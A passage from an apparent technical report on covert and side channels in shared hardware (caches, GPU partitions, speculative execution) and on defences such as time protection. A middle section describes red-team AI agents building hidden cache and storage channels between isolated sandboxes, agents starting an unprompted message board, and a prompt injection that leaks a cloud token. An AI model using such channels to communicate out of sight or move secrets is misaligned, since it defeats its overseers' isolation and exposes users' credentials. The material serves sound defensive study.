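The table below simplifies his example, a small file system. To read a file, a program must first open it. Opening requires read permission and adds the program to the file's list of readers. To write to a file, a program must first lock it, which requires write permission. Locking fails if another program has the file open or locked.

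| Property | Read | Write | Lock | Open | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | R | M | | | |
| Lock | (R) | R | R, M | R | (R) |
| List of readers | R | (R) | R | R, M | R, M |

The entries in brackets are indirect. For example, writing depends on whether the program holds the lock. Whether it can get the lock depends on the list of readers, so the analyst adds an R for that list in the "Write" column. The analyst continues until there are no new entries to add.

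Only a row with both an R and an M can be a storage channel, because one program has to change the property and another has to detect the change. The analyst checks each possible pair of operations in these rows and can reach one of four conclusions:

1. The access rules already let the two programs communicate this way. This is true if one may write a file's contents and the other may read them.
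2. The receiver learns nothing useful.
3. The sender and the receiver are the same program.
4. There may be a covert channel.

The list of readers leads to the fourth conclusion because it permits the file-lock signal that Lampson described. When a secret-level agent opens a public file, a public-level helper can't lock it. An analyst can find this channel through a routine check of the table. In Kemmerer's full example of eight operations, the lock and the list of readers were the two properties that could serve as covert channels.

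The result is only as complete as the description of the system. Gligor compared a table based on the manuals of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of its source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one of three internal variables, and a third for another. Automated tools can also produce false alarms. One tool flagged 68 suspicious flows of information in the design of SCOMP, a high-security system made by Honeywell, but only 14 of them caused covert channels.

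Kemmerer's shared resource matrix works for storage channels and can find some timing channels, although the University of Texas paper *Detecting Covert Channels* states that it doesn't work for timing channels. Kemmerer added a row for the system clock and used the table to find a timing channel in the way programs take turns on the processor. He already knew that the programs shared a processor, though, and the table can't reveal a channel through a resource that nobody has listed. On a modern server, the analyst would have to list hardware such as caches and memory controllers.

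### How much a noisy channel can carry

The next question is how fast the channel is. Kemmerer estimated this for two programs that take turns on one processor. Switching between them takes 1 millisecond, and the sender encodes n bits in how many microseconds it keeps the processor before giving it up. His figures closely follow the formula

rate = n / (0.001 + 2ⁿ × 0.000001) bits per second.

With one bit per turn, the rate is 998 bits per second, and switching takes up nearly all the time. The rate peaks at 6,369 bits per second with 8 bits per turn. With 12 bits per turn it falls to 2,354, because the sender may have to wait up to 4 milliseconds to send one value. These are upper limits for a machine that runs nothing else.

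Other programs add noise, so some bits arrive wrong. The simplest model is the binary symmetric channel, in which a 0 turns into a 1 as often as a 1 turns into a 0. Its capacity, the highest rate at which information can get through with as few errors as the two programs like, is

C = R(1 − H(e)).

R is the number of raw bits sent per second and e is the fraction that arrive wrong. H is the binary entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the receiver still is about each bit after seeing it:

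H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If e is 0, H(e) is 0 and the capacity equals the raw bit rate. If e is 0.5, H(e) is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the receiver can do no better than guess each bit at random.

Take R = 10,000 and e = 0.05. Then H(0.05) is about 0.286, and

C = 10,000 × (1 − 0.286) ≈ 7,100 bits per second.

An error rate of one bit in twenty therefore reduces the sender's speed by a little under 30%. At the reduced speed, sending a 256-bit cryptographic key takes about 36 milliseconds. Sending one terabyte, roughly the size of a model with 500 billion 16-bit weights, takes about 35 years.

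Sending data at close to the channel's capacity requires complex codes and long messages, so a short key would take longer than 36 milliseconds to send, but the extra time would not protect it. If the sender repeated each bit nine times and the receiver took the majority value, the key would take 0.23 seconds to send and arrive without errors more than 99% of the time.

Real noise often affects one bit value more than the other. In the disk example, a third program can make an idle disk look busy but can't make a busy one look idle, so more 0s than 1s are misread. The formula is then only an approximation, and an exact calculation has to treat the two kinds of error separately.

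### The US limits

The US Department of Defense (1985) dealt with covert channels in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which it used to rate the security of computer systems. Systems in the higher classes had to undergo a search for covert channels. The criteria's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds:

- A rate above 100 bits per second is high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as it normally displayed it.
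- A maximum rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, because removing such slow channels could be very expensive.
- Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak.

The table shows how long three secrets would take at these rates and at the rate calculated above.

| Rate (bits per second) | 256-bit key | Customer list of 15 kilobytes | One terabyte |
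|---|---|---|---|
| 7,100 | 36 milliseconds | 17 seconds | About 35 years |
| 100 | 2.6 seconds | 20 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 1 | 4.3 minutes | 33 hours | 250,000 years |
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 14 days | 2.5 million years |

A rate limit therefore protects large files far better than it protects keys. Even the fast channel in the first row is nearly useless for stealing a large model's weights, but a channel that is acceptable under the criteria in most settings leaks a key in less than five minutes.

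Limits on single channels also don't cap the combined rate of several. Gligor warns that programs running at the same time on different processors can use many channels in parallel. Ten channels, each carrying 1 bit per second, could deliver the key in 26 seconds.

### Short messages

Moskowitz and Kang object to relying on capacity alone, because capacity describes a channel's behavior over a very long time. In their example, an error-free channel takes 1 clock tick to send the first bit and twice as long for each later bit as for the one before. After n bits, the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick, which approaches zero as n grows. The channel's capacity is therefore zero, yet it delivers a 4-bit message in 15 ticks.

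This channel could never deliver a whole key, because the later bits would take far too long. In the other example, a channel carries 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, but it could reveal 100 bits of a 128-bit key. An attacker would then have to try at most 268 million possibilities for the remaining 28 bits, which is easy for an ordinary computer.

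One proposal is to add a "small message criterion", which states how long a message the system may leak, how quickly and how accurately. The proposal gives no general values because they depend on the secret. A later survey, *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak would compromise.

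Under this criterion, the rate a company can tolerate also depends on the token's lifetime. If a 256-bit token expires after 15 minutes, a channel must carry at least 0.28 bits per second to deliver all of it in time. A limit of 1 bit per second would leave a thief more than ten minutes to use the token, while at 0.1 bits per second the token would expire with about a third of its bits sent. If the token never expires, a channel at either rate will eventually deliver it.

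## Covert channels measured on real hardware

The American limits of 1985 were set when people used slow terminals and shared mainframes. The coding agent and the neighbour's job on the rented server share much faster hardware, including the processor's cache and perhaps a GPU. Researchers have measured how much data supposedly isolated programs can pass to each other through some of this hardware.

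### How a cache carries a bit

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small memories that it can read much faster than main memory. Server processors typically have three levels of cache. Each core has its own first-level cache, which is the smallest and fastest, and all the cores on the chip share the last-level cache. A hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own part of main memory but normally doesn't divide the last-level cache, so the virtual machines compete for space there.

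The hardware divides the cache into sets, and each piece of data can go into only one of them. On Intel processors of the mid-2010s, a set held 12 to 20 pieces. The receiving program first fills a set with its own data. To send a 0, the sending program does nothing, so the data stays in the cache and the receiver can read it back quickly. To send a 1, the sender loads enough data into the same set to push the receiver's data out. The receiver's next read then goes to main memory and takes noticeably longer.

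Each program touches only its own data throughout, and the receiver learns the bit from how long its own read takes.

Other cache channels use memory that two programs share. For example, a host can keep one copy of identical data for several virtual machines. These channels are more precise because the programs can monitor one piece of data instead of a whole cache set. They don't work if the programs share no memory, and some cloud providers have turned off this kind of sharing for security reasons.

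### An error-free connection on Amazon's cloud

*Hello from the Other Side* (Maurice, Weber and colleagues, 2017) showed that cache channels can work in practice despite noise from other programs using the cache, but that standard error-correcting codes are not enough to handle that noise. Some researchers had previously assumed that the noise would make these channels useless, while others had assumed that standard codes would handle it.

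Noise from other programs can turn a 0 into a 1, which error-correcting codes can repair. Errors are harder to correct when they come from the operating system or hypervisor, which regularly pauses programs to let others run. The receiver misses bits while it is paused, and it records bits that nobody sent if it keeps measuring while the sender is paused. Neither program can easily detect that the other has stopped, and the two virtual machines have no common clock.

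If the receiver misses one bit, every later bit shifts forward one position, which can cause errors all the way to the end of the message. For example, if the sender transmits 10110010 and the receiver misses the third bit, the receiver records 1010010. Compared with the original, the fourth, sixth and seventh bits are wrong and the eighth is missing. A code designed to repair occasional flipped bits can't correct these errors.

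Maurice and colleagues borrowed techniques from wireless networks, where devices also lose track of each other when they switch their radios off to save power. Their protocol keeps the sender and receiver in step, then corrects the remaining errors. Between two virtual machines on EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers, the channel carried 45.25 kilobytes per second without errors. It remained error-free under extraordinarily heavy activity on the machine, at speeds between 34.27 and 45.09 kilobytes per second, so the noise reduced the speed by at most about a quarter.

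An SSH login session ran over the channel, showing that it was reliable enough for ordinary software. Even a very small error rate would have broken the connection.

Maurice and colleagues also collected earlier measurements. The table converts some of them to bits per second and adds the time needed to send a 256-bit key at each rate, ignoring errors.

| Test | Conditions | Bits per second | Error rate | Time for the key |
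|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Amazon EC2 | 0.2 | Not given | 21 minutes |
| Xu and colleagues | Virtual machines, quiet | 215 | 5.12% | 1.2 seconds |
| Xu and colleagues | The same, with a third virtual machine | 81 | 28% | 3.2 seconds |
| Liu and colleagues | Virtual machines | 600,000 | 1% | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Maurice and colleagues | Amazon EC2 | 362,000 | 0% | 0.7 milliseconds |
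| Maurice and colleagues | Amazon EC2, heavy activity | 274,000–361,000 | 0% | 0.7–0.9 milliseconds |

The fastest channel in the table isn't the most useful one. Liu and colleagues counted each missing or extra bit as a single error, even though it can make many later bits wrong, so their 1% error rate understates how much of a real message could be corrupted.

At 45.25 kilobytes per second, the 15-kilobyte customer list would take a third of a second to send, and a terabyte of model weights would take about 256 days.

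The EC2 channel relied on Intel's last-level cache holding a copy of everything in the cores' own caches, which let a sender on one core push data out of another core's cache. Intel ended that arrangement in its main server processors in 2017, which makes the simplest version of the channel harder to use. But virtual machines still share a last-level cache, and researchers later found that the directories recording which core holds which data can have a similar effect. Amazon's newer servers also give most virtual machines their own cores, which protects the caches inside each core but not those shared by all the cores.

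### OpenAI's agents in separate microVMs

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had built such a channel during security tests that accompanied the company's move to an offline training environment. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), teams of agents worked in parallel, trying to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary and communicate between isolated sandboxes.

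For the third goal, OpenAI put agents in separate microVMs on the same host and asked them to exchange made-up secrets. The agents had no network connection between them and no writable shared files. They first agreed on a protocol. One agent then pushed selected data out of the processor's cache, and another timed how long the data took to reload.

The agents also used three other channels:

- **Shared storage.** One agent alternated bursts of writing with idle periods, and the other measured the difference in speed. This is the disk channel from the earlier example, with writes in place of reads.
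- **Processor time.** The agents competed for the processor in a shared execution container. Because they shared a container, this result is weaker evidence about the isolation between microVMs.
- **A certificate cache.** Websites use certificates to prove their identity, and OpenAI's offline copy of the web kept a cache of them. A cache like this can reveal whether another agent has recently visited a particular site, much as a shared prompt cache reveals whether another customer has sent the same text.

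The last channel came from software that OpenAI had added to improve isolation. The company can fairly easily give each task its own certificate cache, but it can't divide a processor's cache this way without hardware support.

Tom's Hardware describes most of the four channels as slow and hard for models to exploit, but gives no speeds. The EC2 rates are not a substitute, because Maurice and colleagues were specialists who tuned their protocol to the hardware.

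In most of these tests, OpenAI told the agents which channel to use or gave them a protocol. Across the whole exercise, agents could read the infrastructure's source code, its configuration and documents describing possible weaknesses. They were based on some of the company's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. They used hundreds of billions of tokens. The company ran the tests on isolated copies of its research infrastructure.

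This help makes the exercise a good test of the isolation, because a defender wants to know whether a channel exists before an attacker finds it, and hiding the source code from the testers would only slow the search. But the help also means that the results don't show how likely an agent would be to find and use a cache channel without being asked.

To set up a covert channel without help, an agent would need a reason to contact another sandbox. It would also have to notice that the two shared a processor, choose a channel, write code that worked despite the noise and agree on a protocol with its partner. OpenAI's agents had already found such a reason unprompted when they started their message board on the package service, though the message board took much less skill. The October tests showed that agents can do some of the technical work once somebody has given them the goal and usually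 the channel.

Two copies of the same model working on similar tasks might not need to agree on a protocol in advance, as human spies would, because they might independently choose the same resource and the same way to encode a bit. The published results don't show how often copies would succeed without prior agreement, since the agents could agree on their protocol first.

The tests also concern OpenAI's research environment, which OpenAI distinguishes from the settings where customers use its released models. A customer's agent might run on different hardware, alongside different workloads. Still, tenants in rented computing commonly share a processor, which is the basic condition for a cache channel.

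A prompt injection could make an agent leak data even if the agent has no motive to do so. An attacker could rent space on the server that runs a company's coding agent, then plant instructions that make the agent send its cloud token through the cache to the attacker's program. The token would leave the sandbox without creating network traffic for the company to inspect. Tom's Hardware describes this as possible in principle, and nobody has reported it happening.

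After the tests, OpenAI added checks to its monitoring systems to detect models trying to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that teams of the company's strongest models continuously test whether they can communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

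### Counters shared across GPU partitions

MIG divides a GPU's cache between tenants, which closes the GPU equivalent of the cache channel, but tenants still share some smaller parts of the GPU. Researchers showed in 2023 that MIG instances share part of the address-translation hardware, and that programs can use it to signal across the partition.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured how much data can pass through the hardware counters and the driver that MIG instances share on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a processor with a GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, but its own memory is faster, so the counters record how often the GPU uses each 2-megabyte region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver moves the 64-kilobyte page in use into the GPU's memory.

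The GPU has only 256 of these counters. If one tenant's program uses many regions, the hardware takes counters from other regions, and their counts are lost. One tenant can therefore affect whether another tenant's page moves when expected. The second tenant can detect this because reads get faster once the page has moved.

The shared driver handles requests to move pages one at a time, and it sometimes has to wait for locks that ordinary memory operations also need. One tenant's activity can therefore delay another tenant's page moves.

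The table gives the measured rates. The last column applies the capacity formula for noisy channels, assuming that the rates count raw bits and that errors affect 0s and 1s equally.

| Shared resource | How the tenants share the GPU | Bits per second | Error rate | Capacity after errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access counters, using one set | Separate MIG instances | 8,500 | 1.5% | About 7,500 |
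| Access counters, using two sets | Separate MIG instances | 15,500 | About 5% | About 11,100 |
| Driver's handling of page moves | Separate MIG instances | 8,100 | 4% | About 6,100 |

Using two sets of counters nearly doubles the raw rate but also causes more errors, so the useful rate rises by less than half. All three channels are far slower than the one on EC2, yet each could carry a 256-bit key in well under a tenth of a second.

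The researchers worked out how the counters behave by using a modified driver that a tenant couldn't install, but the attacks need no administrator rights. The researchers ran the attacks on a machine from CloudLab, a research facility, so the rates may be lower on a busy commercial server.

Programs also share the connection between the processor and the GPU. Programs competing for it could slow each other down measurably, but in these tests the delays in the driver were much larger. Links between GPUs raise the same issue wherever they carry data from different tenants.

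NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It described the leaks as coarse-grained and noted that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attacks don't depend on sharing that connection.

The researchers' argument is stronger for covert channels, because a channel that carries thousands of bits per second can leak a key even if each measurement is coarse. NVIDIA's description fits the side channels better, because they reveal general facts about a neighbour's workload rather than its data.

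The findings concern only the GH200, whose close connection between processor and GPU includes a feature that moves frequently used pages. The shared driver matters because containers are currently the only way to give users MIG instances on this module. The results show that separate compute units, cache and memory don't guarantee complete isolation, but not that MIG on other GPUs has the same counters.

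### When the victim does not cooperate

The same shared parts can also serve as side channels, which need no cooperating sender. ETV Bharat quotes an OpenAI post that refers to "hardware side-channels for communication between agents", although these would usually be called covert channels because both agents took part. Wang and Oswald treat covert channels as a type of side-channel attack. The techniques overlap, but whether the sender cooperates matters for estimating the harm.

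A covert sender can choose the clearest signal, repeat it and correct errors, while a side-channel observer has to work with whatever the victim does. In a cache attack without shared memory, for example, the observer learns only which cache set the victim used. That may still be enough to recover an encryption key if the victim's program looks up different data for different keys.

An observer can sometimes get better measurements by interfering with the victim. Maurice and colleagues describe attacks that slow down encryption by constantly removing data from the cache, which gives the observer more time to measure. Another attack exploited a flaw in how Linux divides processor time, so that the victim ran only very briefly between measurements.

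On the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues tried to identify what a neighbour on another MIG instance was running. They distinguished between ten GPU programs with 94% accuracy using the counters, and identified language models with about 90% accuracy or higher using delays in the driver. They also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. A tenant could leak information without using the GPU, because ordinary memory operations on the CPU could also delay the driver.

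These figures come from tests in which the observer chose among known programs. A real neighbour may run a program that isn't on the observer's list, or several programs at once. If the neighbour on the rented server sorts medical images, an observer might learn when the job runs and what kind of program it is, but these tests give no reason to think the observer could see the images.

Wang and Oswald point out that GPUs are in some ways more exposed than ordinary processors. GPUs run thousands of operations at once, which creates many small conflicts that an observer can measure, and they give programs wider access to performance counters.

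### Speculative execution

Another group of attacks can use speculative execution to reveal the contents of memory. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts running them before it has checked the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache.

Suppose a wrong guess makes the processor read a secret byte and then load one of 256 pieces of data, depending on the byte's value. The processor later discards both steps, but the loaded data stays in the cache. An observer who can find out which of the 256 pieces is there learns the byte, so the cache acts as a covert channel out of the discarded computation.

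Spectre and Meltdown, both published in 2018, were the first well-known attacks of this kind. Meltdown exploited processors that let discarded instructions use data a program had no permission to read. Spectre influences the processor's guesses. Because the processor bases these guesses on what happened at similar points before, one program can sometimes cause it to guess wrongly when it runs another.

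This matters for virtual machines if a guest and the host share a predictor. After 2018, manufacturers added ways to keep guest and host predictions separate. VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, found a gap in this separation on several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. The processors protected the host's kernel from a guest's predictions, but not the ordinary host program that emulates the virtual machine's devices.

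The researchers read the host program's memory from inside a virtual machine at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. Reading a 256-bit key would take one second at this rate, but an attacker first has to find the key in memory. The whole attack, including the search, took about 13 minutes and obtained a key that the host program used to encrypt the virtual machine's disk.

Linux developers fixed the flaw by clearing the predictor when the processor switches from the virtual machine to the host program. This slows most workloads only slightly, since modern virtual machines switch to that program fairly rarely. Software can fix some hardware leaks, but the operator has to install the update on the host. A customer who rents a virtual machine usually can't check directly whether the update is installed.

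Speculative leaks are more serious than ordinary covert channels in one respect, because they don't need a cooperating program that already has the secret. An agent in a microVM could in principle read credentials that the operator had kept outside it. In VMScape, the exposed memory belonged to the program running the attacker's own virtual machine, so a credential broker running as a separate process would not have been directly exposed. But each speculative attack depends on a specific, fixable flaw, while cache channels result from sharing that works as intended.

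### Laboratory rates and production servers

Measured rates usually assume that the sender and receiver are already on the same machine. In a public cloud, the provider chooses where each virtual machine runs and may move or stop it at any time. An attacker who wants to receive a message from a particular company's agent has to start a receiver on the same server while the agent is running. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found practical ways to do this. Doing so still takes time and money, which the published transmission rates don't include.

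Noise can reduce a poorly designed channel's useful rate much more than the drop in its raw bit rate suggests. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a third virtual machine cut the raw rate from 215 to 81 bits per second and raised the error rate from about 5% to 28%. Under the same capacity formula as before, the useful rate falls from about 150 to 12 bits per second, a drop of more than 90%. The real loss may be greater, because the formula doesn't account for missing or extra bits.

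The EC2 experiment suggests that noise is not a reliable defense. Maurice and colleagues' channel faced much more noise but lost at most a quarter of its speed, because they had designed the protocol to handle it. Noise on a server protects against simple channels, but a more skilled attacker can often recover most of the lost capacity.

Moving an agent to another server every hour would interrupt an attempt to copy a terabyte of weights, but it would hardly affect an attempt to steal a key. Even the slowest channel in the EC2 table could transmit a key in 21 minutes if there were no errors.

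Placement offers much less protection inside an AI company's own cluster. A company that trains coding agents may run many sandboxes on every host, often with copies of the same model inside. An agent doesn't have to find a particular customer's server, since almost any neighbouring agent could cooperate with it. Sandboxes start and stop constantly, so two given agents may share a host only briefly, but a few minutes would be enough to pass on a password or a test answer.

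## Reducing covert channels

The surest way to close a covert channel between two programs is to run them on separate hardware. Where that costs too much, an operator can partition or clear the shared hardware, make the signal harder to read, or watch for programs that use the channel.

### Separate hardware

A coding agent with a server to itself shares no cache, disk or memory connection that another job could measure, but much of the server sits idle. For example, if an AI company runs 1,000 sandboxes that each need two processor cores, it could fit them on 32 servers with 64 cores each. Giving each sandbox its own server would take 1,000 servers and leave 62 cores idle on each.

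| Arrangement | Servers needed | Cores in use | Sandboxes that can still signal through a shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sandboxes share servers | 32 | 98% | Any two on the same server |
| Ten projects of 100 sandboxes, each project with its own servers | 40 | 78% | Those in the same project |
| One sandbox per server | 1,000 | 3% | None |

Separating the projects takes only 25% more servers, while separating every sandbox takes about 31 times as many. Separating projects takes more servers as the projects get smaller. A hundred projects of ten sandboxes would need 100 servers, each less than a third full. Separating projects also doesn't help in an evaluation where agents on the same project mustn't exchange answers.

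Giving a whole GPU to a job that fits into one of seven MIG instances leaves six sevenths of the chip idle. On NVIDIA's GH200, however, MIG did not stop the channel through the shared counters. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that a second program had to use about 360 to 380 pages of memory to displace the first program's counter, whether MIG was on or off. Short jobs can instead take turns using the whole GPU, if the operator clears it between tenants.

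A less demanding step is to keep different tenants off the same processor core. Many processors use hyperthreading to run two programs on one core at once, and the programs share so much of the core that software can't divide it between them. The operator can turn hyperthreading off or run only one tenant's programs on a core at a time. Tenants on separate cores still share the last-level cache and the connection to memory.

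Even separate servers may share a network and a power supply. Wang and Oswald note that a chip's power consumption can reveal information about what it is computing.

### Dividing a cache by colour

For programs that do share a processor, the most thorough software design is time protection. It aims to keep a program's speed from depending on what programs in other security domains do. A security domain is a group of programs that the system keeps apart from other groups, such as all the programs belonging to one tenant. Ge, Chothia and colleagues built time protection into an experimental version of seL4, a very small kernel known for its formal proofs, and described the work in *Time Protection* (2018). They published their final results in 2019.

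Several cores use the last-level cache at the same time, so the kernel can't just empty it when one program stops and has to divide the space instead. Memory comes in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and a page's physical address determines which cache sets its data can occupy. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same "colour". If the kernel gives the agent only red pages and the neighbour's job only blue ones, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

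The number of colours is

colours = S / (w × P),

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of pieces of data that fit in one set, and P is the page size. The second-level cache on the researchers' Intel machine held 256 kilobytes with eight pieces per set, which gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. The first-level cache held 32 kilobytes, also with eight pieces per set, so it had only one colour and the kernel couldn't divide it.

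Cache colouring leaves each program with a smaller cache. It also prevents domains from sharing pages, so each domain needs its own copy of common software libraries. The last-level cache on the test machine had 32 colours, enough to give eight tenants four each, but a large cloud server may have many more tenants. Some Intel processors can divide the last-level cache in hardware instead.

The researchers tested the colouring with a known attack, in which a program on one core monitored cache use while another core decrypted a file. The pattern of cache use revealed the secret key without colouring, but with colouring the program no longer detected any of the other core's activity.

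### Changing from one program to the next

If the agent and the neighbour's job take turns on one core, the agent may leave traces in the first-level caches, the store of recent address translations and the branch predictor, which guides speculative execution. Time protection removes these traces whenever the core changes domains:

1. A timer stops the agent. The kernel blocks the agent's interrupts, the signals with which devices and timers demand attention.
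2. The kernel switches to a separate copy of itself that serves only the neighbour's domain, and lets that domain's interrupts through.
3. It clears the first-level caches, the address translations and the branch predictor.
4. It loads the few kilobytes of data that both copies of the kernel still share, so that the neighbour always finds them in the same state.
5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer went off, then starts the neighbour's job.

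The researchers measured the leaks that occur without some of these precautions. When both domains shared one copy of the kernel, a program could signal by choosing which system calls to make, because different calls load different parts of the kernel into the cache. This channel carried 395 bits per second even though the programs' own memory was coloured. Without the blocking in step 1, a program could signal by setting a timer to go off during the other program's turn, which conveyed 0.9 bits per turn.

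The wait in step 5 is necessary because the cleaning takes a variable amount of time. Before the processor clears a cache, it has to write any changed data back to memory, so the agent can lengthen the switch by changing more data. On an Arm machine, a program that measured this delay learned 1.4 bits from each switch. With a fixed wait of 62.5 microseconds, the researchers found no evidence of a leak.

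### What still leaked

Ge and colleagues measured each channel by its mutual information, the average number of bits the receiver learns from one observation. Because a finite set of measurements can show a small apparent leak where none exists, they shuffled their data a hundred times to break the link between what the sender sent and what the receiver saw, then calculated the highest value they would expect from chance at 95% confidence. The table gives the results for the Intel machine in thousandths of a bit.

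| Shared part | No protection | Time protection | Highest value consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The measurements can't resolve differences below one thousandth of a bit, so the small excess for the instruction cache means little. The leak through the second-level cache is real, and the researchers traced most of it to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data a program is likely to need and keeps a record of earlier patterns. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still slightly above the limit for that test. The rest probably came from the instruction prefetcher, which software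 can't turn off.

Even a twentieth of a bit per observation adds up. If two programs take turns running, switching every millisecond, the receiver gets 500 observations a second and the channel leaks about 25 bits per second. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about ten seconds at that rate, or under two minutes with 10-millisecond turns.

On the Arm machine, none of these channels showed a definite leak after protection. But that processor was already old, and the researchers had earlier found that newer Arm cores keep traces that software cannot clear.

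The protection slowed the machines little. Each switch took about 30 microseconds on the Intel machine, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn. Emptying all the caches took 271 microseconds, or almost 3% of a turn. With half the cache and the fixed wait, a set of scientific programs ran 3.4% slower on average on Intel and 1.1% slower on Arm. The worst slowdowns were 11% on Intel and 7% on Arm.

Those programs are decades old, and the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to port to the prototype, which lacks the environment that ordinary software expects. A coding agent's compilers and test suites might slow down more with a smaller cache. Time protection would also be much harder to add to Linux than to seL4, because Linux keeps far more data that all programs share.

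### Processors that can clear themselves

The researchers had no usable way to clear only the first-level caches on Intel's processors, so the kernel had to load enough data and instructions to push the old contents out. This relied on guesses about how the processor replaces cache contents. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), some leakage remained on the hardware even when the policy was total separation between domains.

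*Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed fence.t, a new processor instruction that clears any traces a program has left on a core. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions, so researchers can add their own. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues compared three versions of fence.t.

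The simplest version cleared the caches, address translations and branch predictors, but the team found that smaller circuits also held traces, including one that selects which cache entry to replace and another that selects which memory request goes next. The most effective version therefore clears everything on the core except the few things a program needs to continue, such as its place in the code and the values it is working on, so the designers don't have to find every circuit that might leak. A separate setting delays the end of the instruction until a fixed time after the timer goes off.

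At 1,000 switches per second on a 1-gigahertz processor, the instruction would take up 0.3% of the running time if the first-level cache sends changes on immediately, and 2.1% if it saves them up. The extra circuits enlarged the chip by 0.13%. The processor's core runs instructions in order, unlike those in most server processors. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapts the idea to a more complex core that reorders instructions, and reports full protection with an overhead of 1.0%. Both designs protect programs that take turns on one core, and an operator can't add either to a processor that lacks it.

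Time protection also makes it harder for two domains to exchange data they are allowed to exchange. If the coding agent hands its results to a checking program through shared memory, both programs use the same part of the cache. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection*, described tests of three ways around this on seL4:

- Copying the data between separate pages closed the channel, but added about 19–34% to the cost per page.
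- Reserving some colours for shared memory wastes cache space, and typical Arm boards have only 16 colours.
- Loading other data to push out the shared data still leaked when the shared area was large, partly because the cache chose at random what to replace.

The seL4 researchers have since moved to a last-level cache that can clear one partition at a time. In September 2026 they were still adding the fixed wait that clearing requires.

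### Why memory connections are hard to divide

Colouring works because the kernel can choose where a cache stores data, but the bus between the processor and memory only passes data along. As with the shared disk described earlier, a receiver detects a sender's heavy use while it is happening, so clearing the bus afterwards would achieve nothing. The kernel also can't schedule individual memory requests, because it never sees them.

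Hardware could divide the bus into fixed time slots. With eight tenants, each would get every eighth slot. Unused slots would have to stay empty, because giving them to another tenant would reveal that their owner was idle. A tenant could therefore never use more than an eighth of the bandwidth, even if the other seven were idle. Intel offers a feature that limits each core's memory bandwidth, but the limits are approximate, and Ge and colleagues don't consider them strict enough to stop a covert channel.

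They left the bus out of their tests. To confine a program that might leak deliberately, they require that only one domain run at a time across all the cores, so the neighbour's job would have to wait while the agent runs. For public clouds, they aim to stop only side channels, because virtual machines can communicate with the outside world anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply if the operator has cut off the agent's network access, since a covert channel may then be the only way out.

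### Coarse clocks and noise

A receiver needs a clock to read a timing channel, so an operator can try to make its clock less accurate. In 1991, Wei-Ming Hu described fuzzy time, a set of techniques for a high-security system that ran several virtual machines on a VAX computer. The system added noise to every clock a virtual machine could use, including indirect ones such as the time at which a disk operation finishes. Fuzzy time works against bus and cache channels, since the receiver has to measure time in both.

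A receiver can partly compensate for a coarse clock by repeating an operation many times. Suppose that reading from main memory takes 100 nanoseconds longer than reading from the cache, and that the agent's clock advances once every millisecond. One read is far too short to measure, but 10,000 slow reads take a full tick longer than 10,000 fast ones. The coarse clock makes the channel much slower but doesn't close it. A program can also make its own clock by counting how often it repeats a simple calculation. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to deny programs access to real time except in extremely constrained settings.

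Some research systems go further and give programs only virtual time, which doesn't depend on the activity of neighbouring workloads. StopWatch runs three copies of each system and releases outputs at the median of the three times. Ge and colleagues describe it as effective but very slow.

The capacity formula for a noisy channel shows how much random delay can achieve. At 10,000 raw bits per second, an error rate of 0.05 left a capacity of about 7,100 bits per second. Suppose the operator adds enough noise to raise the error rate to 0.4. Then H(0.4) is about 0.971, and

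C = 10,000 × (1 − 0.971) ≈ 290 bits per second.

The noise has removed 96% of the capacity, but a sender using an ideal code could still transmit a 256-bit key in less than a second. If the sender instead repeated each bit 401 times and the receiver took the majority value, the transfer would take about ten seconds and the whole key would arrive correctly more than 99% of the time.

To cut the capacity to 1 bit per second, the operator would have to raise the error rate to about 0.494, so that the receiver reads only 50.6% of the bits correctly. Delays that large would probably slow down honest programs considerably, and at 1 bit per second the key would still get through in a little over four minutes.

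### The pump

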